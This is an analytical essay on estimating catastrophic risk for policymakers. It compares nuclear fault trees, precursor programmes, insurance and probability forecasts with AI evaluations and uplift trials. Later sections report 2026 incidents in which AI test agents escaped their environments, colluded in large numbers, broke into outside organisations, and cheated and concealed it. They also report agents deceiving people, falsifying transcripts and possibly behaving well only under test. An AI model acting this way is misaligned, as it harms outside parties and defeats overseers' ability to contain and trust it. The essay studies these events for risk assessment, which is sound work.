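That is good advice, and many warnings about AI do not follow it. But the comparison also implies obligations for AI developers. At Los Alamos, the people who wanted to set off the bomb did the calculation before the test. They did not ask Teller for an observed case of the atmosphere igniting, or go ahead on the grounds that his fear was speculative. A developer who followed their example would investigate, before releasing its agents, whether they could build such a botnet.

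Diario Las Américas goes further and argues that a true calculation answers yes or no and does not produce "a percentage to frighten people with". The calculation that ruled out igniting the atmosphere came close to that standard because the physics of energy loss was well understood. The next big question the same community faced, the yield of the 1954 Castle Bravo test, was harder to settle by calculation. Its designers were as able as the people who had studied the atmosphere and knew how much was at stake, but they predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They had treated one form of lithium in the bomb as almost inert, and it supplied much of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

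No one has found an equation for AI that compares two known quantities and shows that one must always be larger. Researchers can test the botnet question with experiments, but these will show what particular agents did under particular conditions, which is weaker evidence than a law of physics.

### Reactors and fault trees

The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, was the first full attempt to estimate the risk from nuclear reactors, machines with thousands of parts. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led it. No commercial reactor had yet had a major core melt, in which the fuel overheats and liquefies, so his team calculated the probability of one from smaller failures that had happened.

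They used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one safety system and traces it back to pumps, valves, switches and people. Suppose that a cooling system has two pumps, either of which is sufficient, and each fails to start once in 100 attempts. If they fail independently, both fail together once in 10,000 attempts. Now suppose that they share a power supply that fails once in 1,000 attempts. The chance of losing the cooling is roughly the sum of the two:

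1/10,000 + 1/1,000 ≈ 1/900

An analyst who leaves the power supply off the diagram will underestimate the danger by a factor of eleven, even with perfect data on the pumps.

Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. In the summary that most people read, they compared the danger to the public with that from meteorites. Critics objected, and the Commission asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In September 1978 the group reported that it could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but that the study had greatly understated its own uncertainty. The group also praised the method and urged regulators to use it more. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

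About ten weeks later, on 28 March, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost much of its cooling water through a valve that had stuck open. The operators thought the valve had closed because of a misleading indicator light. They believed the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and the accident killed nobody directly.

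American reactors had by then run for fewer than 500 reactor-years. At Rasmussen's rate, the chance of a core melt in that time was between 2 and 3 per cent. One accident cannot refute the estimate, but it should lower confidence in it. The worldwide record also suggests that the estimate was too low. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the three reactors at Fukushima make five large core melts in roughly 14,500 reactor-years of operation by 2011, or about one per 3,000 reactor-years. The comparison is loose, since the study covered only two American designs.

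The study's diagrams of how accidents could happen were much more accurate than its estimate of the total risk. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe. Rasmussen's team found that small leaks, routine disturbances and operator mistakes contributed more to the risk, and the accident at Three Mile Island combined all three. An engineer could have used the list of likely causes to decide which problems to look for, even while ignoring the total.

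### Correcting for a flawed argument

Lewis's complaint applies to any calculation that ends in a very small number. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned it into a formula. An expert who calculates that a catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion chance has really given its probability on the assumption that the argument is sound. The reader also needs to allow for the possibility that it is not. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

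P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose that a safety report puts the risk of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion, that 1 in 1,000 such reports contains a serious flaw, and that the risk is 1 in 100 if this one is flawed. The chance that the report is sound and the catastrophe happens is about 1 in a billion. The chance that the report is flawed and the catastrophe happens is 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000. The total risk is therefore about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the reported figure. Almost all of it comes from the chance of a mistake, so making the original calculation more precise would barely change the total.

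The 1 in 1,000 figure is at the low end of estimated error rates in medicine. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if all papers were scrutinised as closely as those in the top journals. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in 1 to 2 per cent of cases, even though a mistake can kill. Errors can occur in the arithmetic, the model (as at Castle Bravo) or the underlying theory. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody then knew that radioactive decay heats it.

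Their main test case was the fear that a particle collider might destroy the planet. One influential safety analysis put the risk from an American collider below 2 in a billion a year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument had about a 0.3 per cent chance of being flawed. After the collider had run for five years, two researchers pointed out an actual flaw in the argument, which was that the Earth's survival so far was weaker evidence of safety than the analysts had assumed. The researchers' corrected estimate of the risk was still tiny.

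Courts could face the same difficulty. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist who analysed a later collider spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support that number. A judge who hears it learns that the physicist is confident, and should ask how anyone checked the reasoning.

One objection to the formula is that extra uncertainty could lower a risk estimate as easily as raise it. It can hardly lower estimates near zero, but it does lower high ones, and this matters for AI. Suppose someone argues for a 90 per cent chance of catastrophe, and a legislator thinks the argument has an even chance of being unsound, in which case the risk would be 5 per cent. The legislator's combined estimate is then 47.5 per cent. Anyone who uses the formula to challenge complacent developers also has to accept that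 it lowers the estimates of confident pessimists.

The other objection is that no argument is certain, so the formula would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of a way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so holding on to it seems no safer. The second term matters only when there is reason to think the risk would be substantial if the argument failed. To shrink that term, they recommend having other teams repeat the calculation and finding independent arguments for the same conclusion, so that one can fail without bringing down the rest. They also recommend using the same model to predict smaller, more frequent accidents, which people can count.

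### Pricing attacks that have not happened

Insurers normally set prices from past claims. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, they had too few claims to price terrorism cover, and Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002. Under the act, certain insurers must offer this cover, and the federal government pays most of the losses above a threshold.

*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) describes an exercise that grew out of this arrangement. Every year the Treasury writes a detailed account of an attack and asks insurers what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. Insurers consult their policies and estimate the property damage, lost business and disability claims. All but the smallest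 insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90 per cent respond. Modelled losses from one scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, exceeded $240 billion. The programme costs the government between $4 million and $7 million a year.

Daniel Carpenter, a professor of government at Harvard, and his co-authors want a similar exercise for AI, in which officials would write scenarios such as an AI-triggered financial collapse and insurers would estimate the losses. The exercise would cost little, and estimating the damage from a scenario often shows which precautions would reduce it. It would also meet part of the demand for casualties, because a specific event with itemised losses is much easier to argue about than "catastrophe".

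The exercise estimates only the cost of an attack, but an insurer also needs the probability to set a price. The expected annual loss is the cost multiplied by the probability of an attack that year. A $240 billion attack with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year costs $240 million a year on average. At 1 in 100,000, it costs $2.4 million. Because the insurers assume that the attack happens, their answers do not show the Treasury which of these figures is nearer the truth. Carpenter and colleagues expect underwriting to play down the least plausible catastrophes, but it will do so only if someone estimates how plausible each one is. They also concede that an AI catastrophe might cascade across the world in a way that a scenario about one city or one industry would miss.

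CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends a federal database of AI incidents, because insurers lack data on how often losses occur and how large they are. It warns that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, whose buyers would collect interest from AI developers and bear losses if a disaster struck. Developers with better independent safety scores would pay less interest. That would reward caution only if the scores were accurate, and nobody has yet checked such a score against actual disasters.

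No form of insurance works for extinction, because there would be no government left to pay a claim. Trout (2024), who proposes that the government indemnify AI developers and charge them according to their risk, notes that existential risks are an exception to part of his argument.

### The dispute over AI risk probabilities

Estimates of the probability that AI will kill everyone have none of this apparatus behind them. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make the most careful case for setting them aside. They are computer scientists, and they consider three ways in which a forecaster might justify a number to a sceptic:

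- *From past cases.* A car insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers, who form what statisticians call a reference class. Extinction by AI has no such class. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither tells them whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
- *From a theory.* Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that links size to frequency. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and government.
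- *From judgement.* Without cases or a theory, the forecaster is guessing, and the guesses differ enormously.

Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI varied widely in a forecasting tournament held in 2022. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance of it happening by 2100, and a quarter of the experts gave 12 per cent or more. Among forecasters with strong records on other questions, the median was 0.38 per cent. Participants argued for months and were offered money for persuading others, but few changed their minds.

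A good record on ordinary questions does not help much either, because a forecaster might be excellent on elections and still exaggerate every rare danger. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that this fault is undetectable, which overstates the problem. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is identical except that she never gives a probability below 1 per cent, and calculate that it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to tell the two apart by a standard scoring method. But they give the forecasters different sets of events, so most of the difference in scores comes from luck. If both answered the same questions, as people in tournaments do, the number would fall to about 100,000 by a rough calculation, or about 1,000 if all the questions concerned events with a true chance below 1 per cent. Even 1,000 is a great many, and skill at forecasting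 rare floods or bankruptcies might not carry over to AI.

Their deepest objection is that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They conclude that officials who rely on a probability must be able to explain where it came from. They want governments to adopt measures that would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development.

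Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, replied on the legal website Lawfare in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024). He pointed out that much existing law would fail their political test, since governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without precise probabilities. When a technology carries a serious but unquantified chance of catastrophe, he recommended that governments follow "maximin", choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. He regarded SB 1047, then awaiting Governor Newsom's decision, as a small step in the right direction.

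He also thinks that forecasters can do better than guess by dividing extinction into steps, using precedents to estimate the probability of each, and multiplying the probabilities. They can use computers' victories over people at chess to estimate how likely AI is to surpass humans generally. Similarly, they can use cases of AI systems cheating on their tasks to estimate how likely AI is to share human goals, and cases of species being driven out by more capable ones to estimate what would happen next.

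Tokson is right that the lack of a precise probability doesn't justify doing nothing. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes the same point about the space shuttle Challenger. The engineers who warned against the launch had no large trials to draw on, and NASA still had to decide. The rest of his reply is weaker. Maximin ignores probability, so it can justify any precaution against any imagined outcome that is terrible enough, and it gives no guidance when disaster could follow with or without the policy. Tokson also relies on a survey in which, he writes, most AI experts gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or something equivalent. In the largest such survey, run by AI Impacts in 2023, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents did so, depending on the question's wording.

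The multiplication does not produce a usable number either. Suppose there are three steps and the precedents leave each one anywhere between 10 and 90 per cent likely. The product then lies between 0.1 and 73 per cent. The average can mislead as well. If each step is equally likely to have a probability of 10 or 90 per cent, the average product is 12.5 per cent, yet in half of the eight possible combinations it is below 1 per cent. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a contest essay by Bates, uses this effect to argue that averages mislead when the steps are this uncertain, and puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6 per cent. His inputs are contestable, like everyone else's, but he is right that a single percentage hides whether the forecaster expects moderate danger or is unsure whether the danger is very small or very large.

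Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument about the numbers. No published probability of extinction from AI is based on a tested method, and legislators should not write one into a statute or a cost-benefit calculation as though it were. But their policy conclusion does not follow. They also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and as one reader commented beneath the essay, that claim requires the same kind of estimate they call unreliable.

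### Which parts of an AI risk model have a tested mechanism

Extinction is also the hardest case, and the disputed rules mostly concern smaller disasters. A legislator can treat an AI risk model as Lewis treated the reactor study, by setting aside the overall risk estimate and examining the steps behind it.

| Step | How well tested is the mechanism? |
|---|---|
| Training teaches an AI system behaviour its developers did not want | Well tested, and seen in use |
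| AI agents break into computers without permission | Seen in use |
| Agents take over and hold much of the internet | Not tested as a whole |
| A model gives a novice useful advice on making a pathogen | Partly tested |
| The novice succeeds in making and releasing it | Hardly tested |
| A released pathogen spreads widely | Well understood for natural diseases, much less for engineered ones |
| An AI system evades all attempts to shut it down | Tested only in fragments |
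| That system kills most or all people | Not tested |

The first step has the sort of support that the chlorine reactions had in 1974, and even sceptics accept it. The Breakthrough Journal essay that dismisses p(doom) explains how OpenAI's agents came to break into Hugging Face. During training, cheating that went unnoticed earned a reward, so the agents learned both to cheat and to conceal it. They applied what they had learned when their testers gave them impossible tasks, huge computing budgets and a poorly secured environment. The essay adds that OpenAI deliberately ran this test without the standard safeguards in its commercial products, and that there is no clear evidence of such dangerous behaviour in released models with reasonable protections. This caveat limits how often the mechanism will cause harm in ordinary use but does not cast doubt on the mechanism itself.

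Misuse by terrorists can partly be analysed in the same way. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, and his colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center wrote a "pre-mortem", an analysis of a failure before it happens, for an AI-enabled attack. In an interview in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), he takes his threshold for such an attack from existing AI laws and predicts that it would probably involve either an open-weight model, which anyone can download, or a poorly protected model that a company controls. Like Rasmussen's list of causes, this prediction indicates where to look without relying on an exact probability. Smaller incidents can also support or undermine it, which is the check that Ord and colleagues recommend.

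The steps near the bottom of the table have little support of this kind. Arguments about them rely on analogies, such as the fate of species that met more capable ones, and on reasoning about what a very capable system would do. This reasoning may be correct, but nobody can yet test its conclusion on a smaller scale, as astronomers can with small asteroids.

Physical limits can sometimes rule out a proposed route to extinction. The Breakthrough Journal essay describes a 2025 study in which RAND, a research institute, tried to rule out ways AI might cause human extinction. RAND could exclude nuclear war because the world has too few usable warheads to kill everyone, though hundreds of millions or even billions of people might die. It could not exclude an AI secretly manufacturing powerful greenhouse gases on an enormous scale. The essay argues that it is odd to suppose an AI could commandeer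 that much industry and still be unable to build more warheads. This objection exposes a weakness in both results, because they depend on what a future AI system could build, and researchers can't measure that the way they can count today's warheads.

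## Using tests and near misses of AI systems

Researchers can measure what today's AI systems do, though not what future systems will be able to do. They can give a model a dangerous task under controlled conditions, compare people who have its help with people who don't, or study cases where a system has already caused trouble. Each method can overstate or understate the danger, so legislators need to know how these errors arise and how people catch them.

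### Capability evaluations

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, even if no one has used it that way. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built one called "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company's computer network. It has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to finish. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

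AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed AISI's other simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", which no model had done before. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May.

A few successes show that a model can complete the attack, but ten attempts are too few to estimate precisely how often it will. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would still lead by a margin as large as 6 successes to 3 nearly one time in five by chance. The result on Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer version had improved.

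Failures are harder to interpret. A model that fails ten times out of ten could still have a success rate of about 26 per cent, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. The test may also be at fault. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial equipment, but in April Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came before the equipment, so AISI declined to conclude that the model was bad at attacking it. Performance also depends on how much computation the testers allow. AISI set a generous limit for its simulated attacks, and the model was still improving when it reached that limit. Testers usually discover that they have underestimated a model by trying again with more computation or better tools, so a legislator who hears that a model failed a test should ask how much computation and which tools the testers used.

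Tests can also become too easy. AISI uses a set of shorter hacking tasks to track the length of task that models can complete with 80 per cent reliability. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then solved almost all the longest tasks in the set, so AISI could no longer use the set to determine the limits of their abilities.

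### From ability to harm

The simulated networks were easier targets than most real ones. They had no defenders and lacked common security tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. The testers also gave it network access at the start. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had network access, but that nobody yet knew whether it could attack well-defended ones.

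Even a realistic test would cover only some of the steps that lead to a disaster. Someone must want to carry out an attack, persuade the model to help despite its safeguards, reach an important system and finish before anyone stops them. Developers can make some of these steps harder by controlling who uses a model, but other developers soon catch up. AISI's tests found that GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for hacking in June 2026, was 4 to 7 months behind the most capable closed models. Once someone has downloaded GLM-5.2, its developer cannot stop them from using it by closing an account.

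OpenAI's assessment of its model Astra shows how a company gets from test results to a judgement about danger. On 7 August 2026, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest level in its own safety framework. It confirmed that rating on 1 September in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

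- Without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems.
- Given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish.

Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark that tests whether a model can exploit known flaws. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI made a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. During the new test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, which it cannot have memorised. In separate expert-led assessments, it broke through the protections of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

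This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability. It is narrower than OpenAI's definition, which covers many critical systems, so the company seems to have chosen caution where there was some doubt. It released the model two days later, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records, and limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. After the release, the danger to the public depended largely on the safeguards.

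OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests where people tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even a high refusal rate is weak reassurance against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have a better than even chance of getting through within eight attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI adds other defences, such as monitoring suspicious accounts.

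### Models that recognise a test

An evaluation is useful only if the model behaves in much the same way outside the test. A model that notices signs of a test might look safer than it is because it performs below its real ability or obeys rules it would otherwise break.

OpenAI tested whether Astra would cheat by giving it extremely hard hacking tasks and leaving an opportunity to break into the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, took that opportunity in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI may have trained Astra to respect limits, or Astra may have recognised the trap. Either would produce a score of zero, so the score cannot distinguish between them.

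Some evidence suggests that models act differently depending on what they infer about their surroundings. In Anthropic's hacking tests, its latest model stopped pursuing its target after recognising that it had reached the real internet, according to IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed an enterprise security problem*. This was the right thing to do, but a model that can tell the real internet from a test can also behave well only in tests. In other runs, Anthropic's model attacked real organisations, apparently because it took them for part of the exercise.

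Testers can look for the problem by making tests more realistic, reading the reasoning a model writes as it works, and comparing its behavior in tests with its behavior in ordinary use. The comparison with ordinary use matters most because the written reasoning may leave something out. If a model passes every test but breaks the same rules once customers have it, the test results did not accurately show how it behaves in ordinary use.

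### Uplift trials

For many threats, whether a model can help a person do something dangerous matters more than whether the model knows how to do it. An uplift trial measures this help by comparing how well people perform a risky task with and without AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an uplift trial on the hazard that worries biosecurity experts most, a novice who uses AI to make a virus.

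The participants were 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on tasks that resembled the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They made a virus that scientists use to carry genes into cells and that is not known to cause disease. Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, had the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests about biology. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

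The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core stages. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

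Other results suggested a small benefit. People with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (69 per cent, against 55 per cent of those without it), and a larger share of them reached the step in question for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. An analysis of all the tasks together estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

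The trial was too small because the work was so hard that few people in either group succeeded. Its designers had expected 19 per cent of novices to succeed without AI and 40 per cent with it. Experts and experienced forecasters, asked separately, had predicted 12 and 27 per cent. These predictions were far too high, and an advocate of regulation who repeated them should admit it. But the forecasters also expected AI to multiply the success rate by about 2.25, and the trial did not rule this out, because that figure lies inside its interval. By a standard calculation, detecting a doubling from 6.6 per cent would take about 500 participants, more than three times as many as took part.

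A sceptic cannot use the result to show that later models are safe. Participants started with models available in June 2025, such as OpenAI's o3, and received GPT-5 only partway through. Many of their difficulties came from errors by the models, such as incorrect genetic sequences and materials lists, which developers may since have reduced. Two-fifths of the participants with AI never showed it a photograph of their work, and practised users might get more help from the same model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as an estimate of the worst case.

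People who fear AI-made pathogens cannot ignore the trial either. Models were already outscoring experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge when it took place, yet participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to pick up from text. Anyone who argues that a model's high score on a written test means it can help a novice succeed in a laboratory has to explain why this trial found so little benefit.

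The organisers supplied the laboratory and the materials, which removed some obstacles that a real attacker would face. The results therefore do not show whether AI would help with those obstacles. Researchers can catch some errors within a trial. For instance, four people in the internet group admitted to using AI occasionally, but excluding them did not change the conclusions. Researchers can only find out whether a result is out of date by repeating the trial with newer models. This trial ended in August 2025 and its results came out the following February, after several developers had replaced the models it tested.

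### The intrusions of 2026

A near miss is an event that could have led to serious harm but did not. During 2026, AI agents taking tests broke into several organisations that had nothing to do with those tests. Those organisations suffered some harm, so these events were near misses only in relation to a catastrophe.

In July a group of agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to. *An OpenAI test model escaped and broke into a real company's servers* (Gold, 2026) reports that Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and reported it to the police before it knew whose agents were responsible.

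Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that studies what AI systems can do, then investigated at OpenAI's offices with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how their test was scored, although early reports had said they were seeking the answers.

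Other organisations disclosed incidents of their own:

- *Anthropic.* In a handful of cases its Claude models reached the internet during tests that should have been offline. They took passwords and a database from one organisation and stole passwords from another, as Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, reported.
- *Meta.* A model broke into another company during a security test, according to Ticong (2026), in *Meta AI Agent Hacked Company During Security Test*. The firm running the test said that the attack was not sophisticated and that the model had not escaped from a sealed environment.
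- *AISI.* The British testers had an incident too. An agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceived real people in the attempt, which Alspach (2026), in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*, found the most troubling part.
- *OpenAI again.* An agent reached non-public files through the statistics website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reports that no patient records turned up among them.

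The number of known incidents depends on how hard people look. Anthropic's breaches went back to April, but the company found them only in late July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to audit its own tests. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, told Gallagher and colleagues that "we actually have no idea how widespread autonomous AI hacking is". A sudden rise in reports can therefore mean that agents have become more dangerous or that companies have started checking. Unlike most incident reports, Anthropic's included a total to compare its incidents with, 141,006 test runs.

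Investigators can also misread a near miss. The METR team spent six days at OpenAI and had more than a thousand very long transcripts to examine, so it left much of the reading to AI agents it describes as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had falsified passages in about 7 per cent of the transcripts the team evaluated, all on a small scale. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, though METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important without a note to that effect. A commenter on the LessWrong posting of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* thought these terms far too restrictive and wanted the access and editorial independence that American investigators have after a plane crash.

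### What the Hugging Face intrusion is evidence of

According to the Breakthrough Journal essay that traces the intrusion to rewarded cheating and a poorly secured test, there is little sign that the agents acted of their own volition, and many of their methods were ones that human hackers have used for decades. METR's account is more alarming in tone and detail. Agents joined the attack even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was outside their assigned task. Some risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments meant to produce information for the others, and together the agents got further than any could have alone.

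These accounts are mostly compatible. METR also found that the trouble usually began with agents that had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. A legislator does not have to decide whether software can have intentions. If training taught the agents to cheat and conceal it, other agents with similar training will probably do the same, so a repeat is more likely than if this had been a freak accident. If weak security was to blame, better security should help. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI all failed to contain their agents within a few months of each other, and few organisations know more about the problem than they do.

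The main disagreement is over how far to extrapolate from such tests. The Breakthrough Journal article compares them to test flights, in which engineers push a prototype to its limits to find out where it fails, and objects to predicting imminent catastrophe from behaviour under those conditions. OpenAI's claim that the safeguards in its products would have prevented the intrusion supports this objection, although the company is judging its own product. The comparison with test flights is less convincing, because engineers choose where to fly a prototype so that a crash will hurt as few outsiders as possible, whereas the agents broke into companies that had never agreed to take part.

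A similar intrusion by a commercial product with its safeguards switched on would be strong evidence against the Breakthrough Journal's reading, and a long period of good monitoring without one would be evidence for it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators of future incidents to ask whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, whether the developer's remedy deals with the cause, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Nuclear engineers have used numerical estimates to answer that last kind of question for decades.

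### How nuclear regulators turn near misses into a rate

Harold Lewis's review of the Reactor Safety Study recommended in 1978 that regulators analyse potentially serious events at working reactors as well as imagined ones. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up the Accident Sequence Precursor Program to do it. A precursor is an event that could have been an early stage of an accident. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the method, which has four main stages:

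1. *Collect reports.* Plant operators must report certain failures and shutdowns. A contractor screens the reports and discards about 85 per cent of them.
2. *Ask what else would have had to fail.* If something has disrupted the reactor, such as a loss of outside power, analysts calculate the chance that the event would have gone on to damage the core. They use models of each plant, built from fault trees and event trees.
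3. *Allow for time.* If a safety system was broken but nothing disrupted the reactor, analysts calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted.
4. *Apply a threshold.* An event normally counts as a precursor if the result is at least 1 in a million. At 1 in 1,000 it becomes a "significant" precursor, and the NRC tells Congress.

Suppose a broken generator raises a reactor's annual chance of core damage from 1 in 100,000 to 5 in 100,000, and nobody notices for three months. The extra annual risk of 4 in 100,000, over a quarter of a year, adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of core damage. That is ten times the threshold, although the reactor ran normally throughout.

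The NRC then adds up the results to get an index of the risk from all the year's precursors. If the events have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, and the reactors ran for a total of *T* years between them, the rate of core damage that the events imply is

(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *pₙ*) / *T*

The sum is the number of disasters to expect, on average, if the same events happened again and the outcome of each were left to chance. For a hundred events that each had a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, the sum is one, even if all hundred ended harmlessly.

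A plain count of near misses can mislead, because one event with a 1 in 10 chance of disaster adds as much risk as 100,000 events with a 1 in a million chance. According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), nuclear operators filed 165 reports in 2024, and ten events qualified as precursors. Two of the 74 precursors in the ten years to 2024 made up about 65 per cent of the total risk. Between 1969 and 2005 the programme evaluated 63,005 events and conditions, according to Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*. Of these, 262 qualified as precursors and three had a chance of disaster above 1 in 10.

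A fall in the number of precursors can also provide reassurance. In the decade to 1997, American reactors had about five precursors a year with a chance of disaster above 1 in 10,000, according to NRC (1998). In the ten years to 2024, they had two in total. Changes in method may explain some of the fall, but the drop is much better evidence of improvement than the absence of meltdowns in both periods.

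The method shares the main weakness of fault trees, since the plant models can leave out a way an accident could happen. The NRC has checked for such errors by comparing the index with the rates of core damage that plants' own risk studies predict. A large disagreement means there is an error in the models, the reports or the predictions.

### A hypothetical calculation for AI

Nobody has built anything like a plant model for AI agents, so these numbers are invented. Suppose agents caused five serious intrusions in half a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning into a catastrophe. Those chances add up to 5 in 1,000 over the half year, or about a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe a year.

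The answer is only as good as the guess:

| Guessed chance that each event becomes a catastrophe | Implied rate per year |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001% |

If companies failed to notice or disclose half of all such events, the true rate would be twice the estimate. If four of the five had a 1 in 10,000 chance and the other had a 1 in 20 chance, the rate would be about 10 per cent a year, nearly all of it from one event. Starting the period just before a cluster of incidents can bias the estimate upward. The same five events would imply only about 0.13 per cent a year if they were spread over the four years since chatbots came into wide use. Next year's rate will be lower if all five had a common cause that developers have since removed, and may be higher if agents have become more capable.

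Investigators could replace part of the guess with evidence by identifying what it would have taken for an intrusion to become a catastrophe. The agents would have had to reach a system whose failure can kill many people, do serious damage there, and escape notice until it was too late to stop them. Security testers can measure how well a hospital network or power company resists the same agents in a controlled exercise. Some evidence about detection already exists. Hugging Face caught its intruders quickly, but Anthropic took about three months to discover its first breaches, so timely detection is not guaranteed.

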